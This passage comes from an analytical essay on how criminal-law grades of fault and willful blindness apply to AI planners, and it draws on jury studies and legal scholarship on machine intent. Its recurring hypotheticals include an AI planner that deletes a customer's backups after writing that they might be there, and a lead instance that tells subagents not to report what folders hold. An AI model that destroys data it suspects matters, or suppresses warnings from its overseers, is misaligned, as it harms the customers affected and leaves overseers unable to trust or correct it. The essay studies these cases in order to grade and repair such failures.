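| Sees a high probability of drugs and refuses an easy check, but still believes there are none | No | Yes, read literally | No |

Some writers think all three rules are too lenient in the third row. The philosophers Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, describe a stranger who offers tourists $100 each to carry suitcases home and won't say what is inside. He tells two nervous tourists that one of their two suitcases is empty. With three tourists, he says that two are empty, so each thinks it more likely than not that his own suitcase is harmless. Husak and Callender say that anyone who would convict the tourist in the original case is unlikely to change their mind because of these assurances.

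This seems right for two or three tourists, but much less so for a hundred. Husak and Callender accept that a suspicion must stop being warranted below some limit. Sarch thinks a credence of 30 or 40% can be enough, and that the threshold may depend on how much harm is at stake.

The Code's rule is also limited to existing facts. For future results, the Code still requires practical certainty. Suppose that when the contractor sent the guard away, he thought there was an 80% chance that somebody was upstairs. If 80% counts as a high probability, he knew under the Code that somebody was in the building. But he could not have been more than 80% sure that he would kill someone, so he was only reckless about the death.

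### Is it as bad as knowing?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that willfully blind people are as culpable as people who know. Sarch calls this the equal culpability thesis and points out that it can mean two things.

The thesis that willful blindness is as culpable as knowledge might mean that a willfully blind person is as culpable as the least culpable person who could be guilty of the crime with knowledge. That reading would treat too many people as if they knew. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud knows what she is doing, but she may not be very culpable. A slightly lazy accountant could be just as culpable, and few people would say that his laziness should count as knowledge of his client's fraud. The thesis is more plausible if it compares two people who are alike except that one knows the fact and the other has deliberately avoided learning it.

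Sarch's main example is the head of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to raise the subject with him again and to avoid discussing it with any engineers who might know. It is hard to see why he should be judged less harshly than an executive who received the investigation's findings and ignored them.

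Alexander and Ferzan judge people by the risks they believe they are taking and their reasons for taking them. They say that the typical willfully blind person is simply reckless. In their view, a courier who thinks there is a 90% chance that he is carrying drugs is nearly as culpable as one who knows he is, because he takes nine-tenths of the risk for the same $100. His refusal to look does not make him more culpable. If he thought the chance was 35%, he would be much less culpable.

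Sarch agrees that the willfully blind are at least reckless and asks what could make them as culpable as people who know. He answers that people have a duty to inform themselves. According to Webster's *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Sarch holds that a willfully ignorant person who is culpable enough for breaching this duty is as culpable as a knowing one, other things being equal. Willful ignorance is therefore as culpable as knowledge only in some cases. Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that the broad version of the doctrine many courts use covers too many people.

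Even if avoiding the truth is as bad as knowing it, critics object that courts are stretching the word "knowingly". Dissenting in *Global-Tech*, Kennedy wrote, "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He thought that judges should not extend a statute by analogy, and that they seldom needed to, because evidence that someone avoided confirmation is often good evidence that the person already knew.

Husak and Callender make the same objection. They argue that some willfully ignorant people, such as the tourist with a one-in-three suspicion, do not have knowledge under any sensible definition. Convicting them of a crime that requires knowledge therefore violates the principle that courts may punish only what the law has already made criminal, even if they are as culpable as people who know. A Nazi rule violated this principle in an extreme way by letting judges punish an act no statute covered,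 using whichever law fitted best.

The Jewell majority replied that the critics were assuming what they needed to prove, since the statute said "knowingly", not "with positive knowledge". That reply works fairly well for a driver who thinks there is a 90% chance he is carrying drugs, but not for a tourist who thinks his suitcase probably contains none. Sarch accepts that the doctrine is a legal fiction, and suggests that legislatures could write it into their statutes where courts have gone too far.

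Someone grading an AI planner does not have to fit willful blindness into a statute's definition of knowledge. They can record the two separately and decide later whether they call for the same response.

### Reasons for not looking

Husak and Callender would also limit the doctrine to people who have good reason to be suspicious, could find out the truth by quick and ordinary means, and stay ignorant to keep a defense in case they are caught. Several federal appeals courts require a similar motive, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in 2007.

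Suppose three people agree to drive the car from Tijuana. All of them think there is probably marijuana behind the panel, and none of them opens it. One leaves it shut so that he can truthfully tell the customs officer he doesn't know what is there, and every version of the doctrine applies to him.

Another driver suspects that her son hid the marijuana and can't bear to have it confirmed. She avoids the truth as deliberately as the first driver, so the Ninth Circuit's instruction covers her. Husak and Callender's definition does not cover her, because she isn't thinking about a defense. The last driver is tired and can't be bothered to unscrew a panel. Husak and Callender exclude laziness, and Posner would probably put him with Janis, who did nothing to keep the truth away. Sarch leans toward a wider reading, on which declining to check is enough if you know it will leave you ignorant, so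 the lazy driver may be willfully blind too.

The mother and the first driver knowingly take the same chance of smuggling drugs, so it is hard to believe that she should be guilty of a lesser crime. This counts against making motive decisive, though motive does sometimes seem to matter. Kennedy asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand is really as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie.

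Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that lawyers and doctors can be justified in staying ignorant of whether a client or patient is telling the truth. A lawyer could hardly defend her clients if she cross-examined them all as a prosecutor would. Hellman thinks that Husak and Callender's test doesn't distinguish a lawyer who stays ignorant for this reason from a drug courier, and proposes asking whether the decision to remain ignorant was justified. The mother's feelings explain why she left the panel shut but don't justify it, so Hellman's test would probably count her as willfully blind, which seems the better result. The drawback is that a jury would have to decide which reasons for ignorance are good. Sarch rejects both tests and bases his own on the duty to investigate.

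### Avoidance, carelessness and bias

All of these drivers suspected something. Suppose three others cross the border in the same car. Each has seen the gap in the trunk, none has opened the panel, and each truthfully tells the officer, "I didn't know."

The first driver, Ana, never wondered about the gap. If a reasonable person would have wondered, she was negligent in failing to inquire. Ben did wonder, but he wanted the $100. He gave a lot of weight to Ray's friendliness and very little to the fact that people don't usually pay strangers to move an ordinary car, so he came to believe the gap was empty. His belief is sincere but biased. Carl thought there was probably marijuana in there and left the panel alone so that he wouldn't find out.

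Ana never considered the possibility of drugs before setting off, whereas Ben considered it and reached the wrong answer. Asking Ana what the gap was for could have helped her, but Ben already had an answer to that question.

While driving, Carl still thought that drugs were likely, but Ben thought there were none. If Ben really believed this, the Code's exception prevents a finding of knowledge, however badly he reasoned. He could still be negligent, or reckless if he remained aware of a substantial risk. Posner's idea of purely mental avoidance makes the two cases especially hard to tell apart. Someone who suppresses his curiosity by willpower still has his suspicion, whereas biased reasoning can remove it.

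Ana and Carl differ in whether they suspected what they would find and chose not to look. Suspicion alone is not enough. Sarch describes someone who is unsure about something and means to investigate, but gets distracted and forgets. His ignorance is inadvertent, even though he once had a suspicion.

The customs officer can't see any of these facts, but some behavior would help reveal them. Suppose a mechanic at a gas station had offered to open the panel for free. Ana would have had no reason to refuse. Carl would have made an excuse. Free information can only help someone who is still deciding whether to drive on, so Carl's refusal would need an explanation, which is that he didn't want to know. Ben is harder to predict. If he was as sure as he says, he should have let the mechanic look, so a refusal would be evidence that he still had doubts.

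A planner can raise the same problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that its exercise covered a real company, it may have reached a sincere but biased conclusion, as Ben did, or it may still have suspected otherwise.

Sarch gives an example in which the bias works before any suspicion forms. A host should realize that his salad dressing may contain traces of seafood, but his dislike of a guest with a seafood allergy unconsciously keeps the thought from coming to mind, so he serves the dressing without checking. Some philosophers would call this willful ignorance. Sarch says it would count as negligence under criminal law, because the host was never aware of the risk, but he argues that the law should treat some people like this host as if they had been reckless.

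## How well do people tell the grades apart?

Ana, Ben and Carl are easy to grade because the example states what each of them was thinking. Jurors are rarely told this much, and neither is a reviewer whose planner writes down little of its reasoning. How people do in the easy case still matters, because if they confuse the grades even when told the state of mind, a reviewer with a complete and truthful chain of thought could choose the wrong grade.

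For decades almost nobody tested how well people tell the grades apart. In 1992 an attorney and two psychologists gave short stories to 46 students at the University of Washington, who could reliably tell apart only the two extremes, intent and negligence. Around the same time the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley found that people did punish knowing harm more than reckless harm. But their participants read every version of a story side by side, which made it obvious what they were supposed to compare.

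### Thirty stories about John

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test. The researchers wrote 30 stories about a man named John who causes some harm, ranging from trivial to fatal, and gave each story five versions, one for each grade and one in which John is blameless. Every version had three sentences, and only the middle one changed. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there because he wants to get on with his carpentry, though he is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them. Knowing versions used phrases such as "practically certain", and negligent ones described him as careless or not paying attention.

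To check the wording, nine professors of criminal law sorted all 150 versions by grade. They chose the intended grade 84% of the time.

The experiments involved 1,326 American adults, 201 of whom did the sorting. Each sorter read one version of each story alongside definitions from Colorado's jury instructions, and picked the definition that best fitted John. Someone guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time.

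| John's state of mind in the story | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | Knowledge (14%) |
| Knowledge | 50% | Recklessness (30%) |
| Recklessness | 40% | Knowledge (42%) |
| Negligence | 48% | Recklessness (31%) |
| Blameless | 88% | Negligence (8%) |

People did well at both ends of the scale and much worse in the middle. When John was reckless, they called him knowing slightly more often than reckless.

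Other participants rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They punished purpose most, negligence less and blameless conduct least, as the Code's drafters would have expected. Knowledge and recklessness fell in between, and their ratings differed reliably in only six of the 30 stories. In one of those six, people punished recklessness more. Showing participants the legal definitions, either once or throughout, made no difference. Even the people who sorted most accurately did not clearly punish knowledge more than recklessness.

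This matters most in homicide cases. In Colorado, a knowing killing carried a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison at the time of the study. A reckless killing carried two to six years, and a judge could give probation instead.

Shen and colleagues suggest that people confuse knowledge with recklessness because the two differ only in how likely John thought the harm was, and the Code doesn't define where "substantial" ends and "practically certain" begins. The other distinctions depend on whether he wanted the harm or whether he was aware of the risk, which are yes-or-no questions.

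### What better wording changed

The instructions may have been the problem. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested revised instructions on 1,613 new participants. The old definition of recklessness described a person who "consciously disregards" a risk, while the definition of knowledge didn't mention disregard. A reader might conclude that only reckless people choose to go ahead, though a person who is certain of the harm makes the same choice. The new definition of recklessness required only that a person be aware of a substantial risk of causing the result.

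Accuracy rose from 40% to 47% for recklessness and from 48% to 63% for negligence, but it fell from 88% to 78% for blameless conduct. Some of these changes may have come from differences in the participants rather than the wording, because the researchers had recruited from a younger, better-educated pool and dropped people who failed an attention test.

They then changed the stories, which gave a cleaner comparison. Some of the original phrases for recklessness had suggested a very high risk. When John "realizes it is very likely" that the harm will happen and acts anyway, 42% of people called him reckless. When he "realizes there is some risk", 70% did. Averaged over the five phrases tested, accuracy for recklessness rose from about 45% to 59%. The 59% is probably too high, because the researchers had kept only nine stories, chosen from those in which people had best separated the two grades.

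People evidently call someone "knowing" when that person's belief is well short of practical certainty. This isn't an unreasonable reading, since the Code itself requires only a high probability when the question is about an existing fact. A participant who grades John as knowing because John thought a crash was very likely has applied that rule to a result.

Better sorting did not affect punishment. With the new definitions, the average punishment ratings were 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness, 3.4 for negligence and 1.4 for blameless conduct. The clearer phrases for recklessness didn't separate the ratings for knowledge and recklessness either. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people can see the difference between knowing and reckless harm under the right conditions, but typically don't think one is much worse than the other. This fits Alexander and Ferzan's view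 that knowledge is just recklessness with a probability of harm close to one, but it is harder to reconcile with the sentences in Colorado.

Some people see intent at far lower levels of risk. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment about an employer who sends a worker to do a repair, and the worker is electrocuted. Thirty-five percent of participants said that the employer had harmed the worker intentionally, even when the employer had put the chance of injury at only 3%.

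All the stories about John concern results, but most of what a planner gets wrong may be about facts, such as whether a folder is in use or whether a target belongs to a real company. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), by most of the same researchers, covers such facts, including whether a man knows that his briefcase holds drugs. People with little or no training applied the four grades largely as the Code assumes. They also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where courts and legislatures usually require knowledge.

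### A suitcase in a brain scanner

If jurors can't reliably tell knowledge from recklessness, there may be no real difference between them. Some legal scholars suspect that judges and jurors choose such labels according to how much they already want to punish someone. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) looked for a difference in the person who acts rather than in jurors' judgments.

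Researchers scanned 40 people while they played a smuggling game. In each round a player saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held something valuable, and decided whether to carry one picked at random through a checkpoint. With one suitcase the player knew he would be carrying the valuable one, while with five he was taking a 20% risk of it. The player also saw ten tunnels, and the number that were guarded showed the chance of a search. Half the players saw the tunnels first and half the suitcases.

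The researchers trained a program to tell one-suitcase rounds from five-suitcase rounds by brain activity alone, using only rounds in which the player agreed to carry the case. They tested it on scans they had not used in training. It was right 71% of the time for players who had seen the tunnels first, but only 32% of the time for players who had seen the suitcases first.

That second figure is strange, because a program with no useful information should be right about half the time. The researchers suggest that players may wait until they have all the information before working out the risks. The order also affected what people did. When there was a 60% chance of a search, players agreed to carry the case 40% of the time if they had seen the tunnels first and 59% of the time if they had not. Still, the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it disappeared when the two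 screens swapped places and each group had only 20 people.

*Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) describes ordinary people as doing only slightly better than a coin flip and presents the 71% as a clear improvement. The comparison favors the program, which chose between two options, while the people sorting the stories about John had five. If we count only the stories in which John was knowing or reckless, and only the answers that chose one of those two grades, people were right about 56% of the time, or 61% with the reworded definitions.

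The program also had the easier job of distinguishing certainty from a 20% risk. When the reckless player had two suitcases, and so a 50% risk, the program was right 55% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Vilares and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundary may be more of a continuum. Their program and the people reading about John both seem to have had trouble when the risk was already high.

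Jones and colleagues argue that the result weakens the case for abolishing the distinction, since the distinction seems to reflect a difference within the person who acts. This argument is only partly convincing, because few people doubted that being sure feels different from being unsure. It is harder to establish that there is a natural gap where the law draws its line, and the two-suitcase result suggests there may be none.

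These results do not show that a brain scan could reveal what a defendant knew. The scanner recorded the players as they decided, but a court has to judge what someone thought months or years earlier, without a scan from that time. The players faced no risk of prison, and they saw the exact odds on the screen. The program learned to recognize "knowing" brain activity from rounds that the researchers had already labeled by the number of suitcases. As they point out, the method therefore depends on the ordinary way of judging what someone knew, which is to look at what they had been told. They also warn that the same pattern of activity might appear in situations that have nothing to do with the law.

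### When the one who acts is a machine

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), an experiment by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart, people were willing to apply at least some of these grades to software. The scenario involved an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new type of fertilizer. Kneer and Stuart varied how sophisticated the system was and asked 347 participants whether it knew of a substantial risk of harm, and how much blame it and its human user deserved.

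Participants were willing to blame the system. How much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it had been reckless, which depended on how capable it seemed. The more sophisticated the system, the more blame participants shifted to it from the user.

Part of this is sensible, because a system that can't represent a risk can't disregard it. But a system that can notice a risk may still miss it, as negligent people do. The experiment measures which mental states people will attribute to a machine, not whether the machine has them. A reviewer may judge an articulate planner reckless when it was only negligent, because it seems too clever to have missed the risk.

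### Which questions a reviewer can answer

The sorting results look better if a reviewer only has to decide whether John noticed the risk, rather than pick one of the four grades. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness then all count as "yes". By this measure, the participants in 2011 were right about 89% of the knowing stories and 87% of the reckless ones. They did worse with the negligent stories, wrongly judging 38% of the time that John had noticed the risk. The reworded definitions reduced that to 27%.

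People were also fairly good at recognizing purpose. They saw it in 78% of the stories where it was present, and mistakenly in only 9% of the knowing stories and 5% of the reckless ones. So, given a clear description, most people can tell whether someone wanted the harm and, somewhat less reliably, whether he noticed the risk. They have much more trouble telling whether he was certain enough to count as knowing.

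It would make sense to ask reviewers those first two questions and to treat the third differently. If a planner writes that a folder "almost certainly" holds customer data, the reviewer can copy down the phrase, or the probability if there is one, and a rule fixed in advance can determine whether it counts as knowledge or recklessness. The rule would have to define "practically certain", which the Code never does, but two reviewers reading the same sentence would then be more likely to reach the same grade.

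The most common mistake about negligence needs a different precaution. Reviewers could be required to quote the line that shows a planner noticed a risk before they record that it did. This is easy for the planner that deleted the customer's backups, because it wrote that the folder might hold them. If reviewers find no such line, the planner may still have noticed the risk, since models don't write down everything, but reviewers should not assume it did just because the risk is obvious in hindsight.

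## Can a machine have a guilty state of mind?

Asking whether a planner noticed a risk assumes that planners can notice things. When the disk-space planner deleted a customer's backups, a reviewer would want to know whether it really believed the backups might be there and went ahead for the sake of its goal. Others might ask whether the planner deserves blame, while the customer mostly wants to know who will pay for the loss.

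Whether something has mental states such as goals, whether it deserves punishment, and whether a court can convict it are separate questions, though people often treat a "no" to one as a "no" to all. A dog that raids a neighbor's chicken coop has a goal, and it looks for another way in when it finds the gate shut. But nobody thinks it deserves punishment as a thief would, and the neighbor asks the owner to pay for the damage. A corporation has no mind apart from the people who work for it, yet a court can convict it of a crime.

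### Who answers for the harm today?

Under current law, an AI system is property. It has no duties, and nobody can sue or prosecute it (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). If anyone is liable, it is a person or an organization.

After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the human safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In another case, a Tesla driver who had switched on Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter.

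Deliberate misuse is fairly easy for courts to handle. Someone who tricks an innocent person into committing a crime is the main offender, and Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* applies the same reasoning to a programmer who builds a robot to hurt somebody. Cases are harder when no human wanted or expected the harm. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for that, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. *Crimes without criminals* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2025) calls such cases "hard AI crime" when no human has the state of mind that the offense requires.

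Some writers would fill the gap by making the machine itself liable, one of three models Hallevy describes in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Critics point out that such a person could not go to jail and might own nothing, so it would mainly benefit the people behind it.

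Another objection is historical. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Those people could be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An AI agent sometimes has no such officeholder.

### Does a planner have beliefs and goals?

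None of this settles whether the machine has a state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do. Their practical worry is that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving the work to a program.

One proposal is to use two approaches that courts already apply elsewhere. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, on this view it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot lied, and it is better to compare the chatbot to a defective product.

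Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law considers people's states of mind partly to protect liberty. If people could be punished for any false statement about a politician, they would hold back some things worth saying, so American law requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit.

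This is a good argument about who should pay, but it is less useful to a reviewer. A standard of reasonable care applies equally to a planner that saw the risk to the backups and one that missed it, though the two need different corrections. The presumption of intent is worse for this purpose, since it would make every careless planner look purposeful.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think that asking whether a machine really intends anything is a distraction, because legal intent has never been a description of someone's inner state. In an American contract case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also attribute intent to corporations. Gervais and Nay therefore describe machine intent as a fiction that a court may adopt for a particular purpose,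 such as deciding whether a company is bound by a contract that its AI agent negotiated. They would not use it to convict the machine, because nobody can meaningfully punish, deter or shame it.

They support the proposal with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers' setup removed software it needed or corrupted its files. In 50 trials the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

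Courts treat persistence as evidence of purpose, but the server experiment shows persistence only toward the assigned task. Hardly anyone disputes that the disk-space planner was trying to free up space. To grade what it did to the customer, we need to know how it dealt with a harm that was not part of the task, which the experiment did not test.

Gervais and Nay list five factors that favor treating a machine's conduct as intentional. The first two, autonomy and persistence, describe the machine. The others are whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, whether its behavior is hard to explain, and whether it works somewhere sensitive, such as a hospital. These are sensible reasons to hold a company responsible, but they would be an odd guide to the machine's state of mind. The same planner would become more "intentional" when it moved from a warehouse to a hospital, and the case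 for intent would be stronger the less anyone understood its reasoning.

Other writers think the legal terms can describe something real in the machine. Lagioia and Sartor (2020), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, define awareness by what it does. A system is aware of its situation if it takes in information, combines it into a picture of what is going on, and predicts what may happen next. It intends a result if it has committed to a plan to bring it about.

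Lagioia and Sartor give the example of a medical robot that gives a patient a fatal drug. In one version the robot has no information about the patient's allergy, and in the other it knows about the allergy and gives the drug anyway, perhaps to save the cost of treatment. They regard these as different malfunctions that call for different repairs. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, whereas the second already has enough information, and more would only make it more dangerous. Grading planners by fault is useful for much the same reason, since the grade helps identify the repair a planner needs.

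Lagioia and Sartor use a model of intention from an older kind of AI, which keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in separate, labeled stores that an engineer can inspect. A language model has no such stores. They suggest asking a system to report its own states, but admit that it could give false reports if honesty interfered with its objectives.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch 2019) relies more on behavior. On its account, a self-driving car has the purpose of hitting a pedestrian if it watches for ways to make the collision more likely and steers accordingly. A car that only foresees the collision does not do this. An AI knows a fact if it has enough of these dispositions: to say yes when asked whether the fact is true, to act as though it is, and to change its plans on learning otherwise. Recklessness works the same way, except that the AI is aware of a substantial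 risk rather than a near-certainty.

In one of Abbott and Sarch's puzzles, a self-driving car aims to reduce the number of shadows on the road because it drives better without them, and pedestrians cast shadows. If the car steers toward pedestrians for that reason, Abbott and Sarch suspect that it hits them on purpose, as a means to an end. But someone who saw only the steering might not be able to tell why the car did it, and so might not know which grade of fault applies.

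Mukherjee and Chang use how a machine works as evidence about the people behind it. For the usual elements of fault, they substitute what the system is built to pursue for intent, what it can predict for foresight, and its safeguards for care. If a developer rewarded a system for getting around copyright protection, that would suggest the developer intended infringement. Telling a system to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence.

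For care, they borrow a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that requiring a second approval for deletions would cost a company $2,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year of losing data worth $1 million. P × L is $10,000, so the company should have paid for the precaution. Mukherjee and Chang would let the system's own predictions help to set P and L.

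Mukherjee and Chang's second stand-in needs some care. The disk-space planner wrote its warning moments before it deleted the folder, and nobody else read it in time, so the log shows what the planner foresaw, which may be much more than the company did. Mukherjee and Chang also count the "embedded knowledge" that a model absorbs from its training data. Almost any risk is described somewhere on the internet, so if this category is read broadly, a large model foresees nearly everything and no planner could ever be merely negligent. But a person who learned in school that old buildings contain asbestos has not necessarily noticed the asbestos in the wall he is drilling into.

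### Do the grades require consciousness?

A more basic objection applies to all of these functional accounts. The Model Penal Code's definitions of recklessness and purpose both contain the word "conscious". A reckless person has the risk in mind, understands that somebody may get hurt, and sees that this counts against going ahead. A machine without that experience and understanding has only produced a sentence about backups and then a command, and we would no more call it reckless than a smoke alarm that detects smoke but has a broken bell.

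Criminal law already separates moral understanding from the grades of fault. Suppose a man strangles his neighbor because a severe delusion has convinced him that it is his sacred duty. He acts purposely, since the death is his conscious object. A different section of the Model Penal Code may still excuse him if his mental illness prevented him from appreciating that his conduct was criminal. Abbott and Sarch cite this defense to show that defendants need certain capacities before it is appropriate to punish them. The defense also shows that a person can act purposely without those capacities.

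Consciousness is a harder problem. Gervais and Nay correctly point out that courts infer states of mind from the circumstances and do not ask whether the defendant had a particular sensation. But an opponent can reply that the inference is reliable only because defendants are human. When jurors hear that the contractor saw a warm stove and muttered "someone's probably up there", they know from their own lives what state of mind usually produces such words. A language model learned to write from human text, so it might produce the same words without any similar state of mind.

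The grades do not depend on conscious experience, however. The contractor's awareness matters because information about the man upstairs was available to him when he decided and could have stopped him. If he had seen the stove but its meaning had played no part in his decision, he would have been negligent. The difference is in how information affects action, and it can exist in a planner whether or not the planner experiences anything.

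The smoke alarm fails this test because it makes no decision that the information could affect. A planner may or may not pass. If it would have kept the folder had the signs of backups been weaker or the deadline a day later, its sentence about the risk probably reflected something it was taking into account. If it would have deleted the folder regardless, the sentence may not have reflected anything it was taking into account. Or the planner may have been callous about the risk, and a callous person who would take any risk is still reckless. To tell which, it would help to know whether the planner used the information for anything else, such as preparing an apology to the customer.

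This reply justifies using the grades as descriptions, but it does not show that a planner deserves to suffer. Abbott and Sarch try to go further. They argue that legal culpability is less demanding than moral blame and consists in behavior that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. A company that learns its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and changes nothing, is culpable in this sense. They think a sufficiently advanced AI could also be culpable in this sense.

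They add that there may be no particular human to blame. A harm can result from many small lapses by many engineers, none serious enough to be a crime, and a legal system that prosecuted every such lapse would be intolerably invasive. Even so, they conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because modest changes to the laws that govern people would work better and cost less.

The law on animals suggests that calling a planner reckless does not excuse its owner. Gervais and Nay note that an owner can be strictly liable for harm done by an animal he knew to be dangerous. Similarly, a company that has learned that its planner identifies risks and proceeds anyway has less excuse for giving it access to a customer's files. Gervais and Nay say that a deployer could be reckless for this reason, and that declining to test a system in a dangerous setting could be willful blindness.

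### Who knows, when the planner is in pieces?

The discussion so far assumes a single planner that either noticed the risk or did not, but larger jobs rarely work that way. One running copy, or instance, of a model may divide the job among subagents, which are other instances that each handle one part. An instance that works for hours may also have to replace its early notes with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

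Suppose a subagent lists the folders on a disk and records that one of them holds a customer's backups. A second instance summarizes the list, and a third reads the summary and deletes the folder. The third instance deleted the backups without knowing what they were, although the first knew.

Courts have faced this problem with companies. Federal rules required banks to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals until 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

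In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's convictions on 31 counts, although the jury had acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. The court approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees knew. It reasoned that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge" and that a corporation knows the sum of what its parts know. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing anything by dividing its work finely enough.

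The objection to this doctrine is that facts known separately by different employees do not necessarily amount to knowledge by the company. Suppose one employee knows the reporting rule, another knows about the withdrawals, and the two never speak. Together they have the facts needed to conclude that a report is due, but nobody has drawn that conclusion. The bank could have worked it out and perhaps should have, which sounds like negligence. Calling it knowledge raises the bank's fault by two grades without evidence that anyone was even aware of a risk.

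Abbott and Sarch describe a narrower version of the doctrine, which identifies culpable interference with the flow of information inside an organization and then treats the organization as if it knew the facts it had prevented itself from learning. This version resembles willful blindness, and it would not cover a case where two employees simply never met. Mukherjee and Chang use the broader version as a model for inferring intent and foresight from a company's technical records.

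The two versions give different answers for a planner that deletes the folder after a subagent has recorded that the folder holds backups. The table shows, for each version, whether the planner as a whole knew about the backups when it deleted the folder.

| What happened to the subagent's note | Adding up all knowledge | Counting only blocked knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The deleting instance read it | Knew | Knew |
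| It was in a shared file that the deleting instance did not open | Knew | Did not know; negligent if it should have opened the file |
| A summary omitted it to save space | Knew | Did not know; the summary may have been careless |
| The lead instance, suspecting backups, told the others not to report what the folders held | Knew | Treated as knowing |

The broad version is appealing for deciding who should pay. The company chose to divide the work and could have arranged for warnings to reach whichever instance did the deleting, so there seems little reason for the customer to bear the loss. But the broad version obscures a difference that matters to a reviewer who wants to prevent the next deletion. Passing the note along would probably have saved the backups in the second and third rows, but it might have changed nothing in the last row, because the lead instance had taken steps to keep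 the information out of the decision.

A planner's knowledge can be divided across time as well as space. If an instance notices in its first hour that a folder contains backups, leaves this out when it summarizes its work, and deletes the folder in its fifth hour, it resembles the couple who forgot the running bath, because it was once aware of the danger but not when it acted. Whether it was reckless depends on whether it saw, when it wrote the summary, that leaving out the warning was dangerous.

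The narrow version also has a gap. Developers often train planners to finish tasks, and warnings get in the way of finishing, so training could produce a planner whose summaries tend to leave out warnings even though no instance ever decides to omit one. No single record would look like interference. The pattern would appear only by comparing many jobs, if the summaries left out warnings more often than other details of the same length and importance. The nearest human case is probably Sarch's dinner host, whose negligence came from his dislike of a guest.

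## How could each grade be defined for a planner?

Legislators wrote terms such as "aware", "practically certain" and "conscious object" with people in mind. For a planner, four facts can replace most of them: the probability it assigns to the harm, the probability its evidence supports, the weight it gives the harm, and whether the harm helps it reach its goal.

Suppose a company's planner needs disk space and finds an old backup. Deleting the backup is worth 10 points to the company, but if the backup is the only copy of a customer's data, the company also loses 100 points. Leaving it alone is worth 0.

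Let p be the planner's credence that this is the only copy, and let w be the weight it gives the customer's loss, compared with the weight the company gives it. A planner with w = 1 counts the loss as 100 points, and one with w = 0.2 counts it as 20. From the planner's point of view, the expected value of deleting the backup is

10 − 100pw

The planner's evidence may support a different credence from the one it holds, which I will call e.

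With these numbers, deleting the backup is unjustifiable if p is above 0.1, because a planner with the company's values (w = 1) would then do better to leave it alone. The *Model Penal Code* also requires a gross deviation from proper care, so deleting when p is only slightly above 0.1 shouldn't be enough for fault. Deleting loses the company one point on average at p = 0.11 and 20 at p = 0.3.

### One deletion, five grades

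In the first version, the company's records show that a second server copies the backup every night, but that server failed last week without reporting it. The planner estimates a 0.5% chance that the backup is the only copy, which its evidence supports, and deletes it. The customer loses the data, but this was an accident, because deleting was the right decision on the evidence.

In the next version, the planner has read an error report about the failed copying but never connected it with this backup. It still puts the risk at 0.5%, although its evidence supports 30%. This is negligence, even if the planner cares about the customer as much as the company does.

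If the planner does make the connection, believes there is a 30% chance that no other copy exists, and deletes anyway, it is reckless. A planner that shared the company's values would expect to lose 20 points by deleting, so the reckless planner must be giving the loss less than a third of its proper weight. If it deletes when it is 99% sure that no other copy exists, it acts knowingly, and must be giving the loss less than about a tenth of its proper weight.

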